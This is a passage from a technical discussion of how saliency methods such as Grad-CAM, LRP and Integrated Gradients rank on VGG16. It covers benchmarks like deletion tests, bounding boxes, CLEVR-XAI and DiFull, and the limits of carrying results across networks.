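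The agreement supports plausibility more than faithfulness. The box marks the object whether or not VGG16 relies on it, so Alber's basketball maps would score badly here even if they are accurate. CLEVR-XAI largely avoids this problem because its plain background gives a model little useful information, but the surroundings in photographs can be informative.

Schulz and colleagues didn't tune IBA on the boxes, but its large lead may partly come from its smooth maps, which concentrate on one region and so fit a box well.

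### What carries over to VGG16

The table compares five methods across four tests. LRP here means a version that passes back only positive contributions:

| Test | Network | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion in both directions, 8×8 tiles | VGG16 | Grad-CAM, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, saliency |
| Bounding boxes | VGG16 | Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients, saliency, Guided Backpropagation |
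| CLEVR-XAI, rank accuracy | Relation Network | LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (tied), gradient, Grad-CAM |
| Patch with no effect | ImageNet-trained network | Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, gradient (LRP not tested) |

Integrated Gradients beats the plain gradient in all four, and LRP beats Integrated Gradients wherever both appear, though by only 0.001 on the boxes. LRP also beats Integrated Gradients on GridPG with VGG19, in a study by researchers who didn't invent LRP. LRP's lead is therefore one of the better-supported parts of the VGG16 ranking, provided LRP uses a rule that favours positive contributions.

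Results from artificial images may not apply to VGG16, because a network that answers questions about coloured shapes doesn't have to deal with textures, backgrounds or a thousand classes. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is imperfect but consider it more reliable than earlier evaluations, because neither the network nor its inputs change between training and testing. This avoids distribution shift within their experiment, but the Relation Network still differs from VGG16, and LRP's success with four convolutional layers may not extend to 13.

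Failures can carry over more easily from one network to another when they follow from a method's formula. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions in every network, so it can confuse two similar objects when only one affects the score. But a typical ImageNet photograph has one main object, and if there are two, VGG16 can use both. This flaw may therefore rarely hurt Grad-CAM's deletion score on such photographs.

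The most direct check of the benchmark would be to run it on maps whose correct order is known. Zheng and colleagues did this on ResNets with maps that contained increasing amounts of noise, and ordinary deletion sometimes ranked the noisier maps higher. A deletion test on DiFull's grids would also work, but it would be easy for the benchmark to pass. Deleting a disconnected photograph can't change the score, so a method that ranked its patches first would automatically do worse in a MoRF test. It would be harder to correctly rank two maps that both highlight the right object but differ in which parts of it they mark as important, and neither DiFull nor CLEVR-XAI has a known answer for that case.
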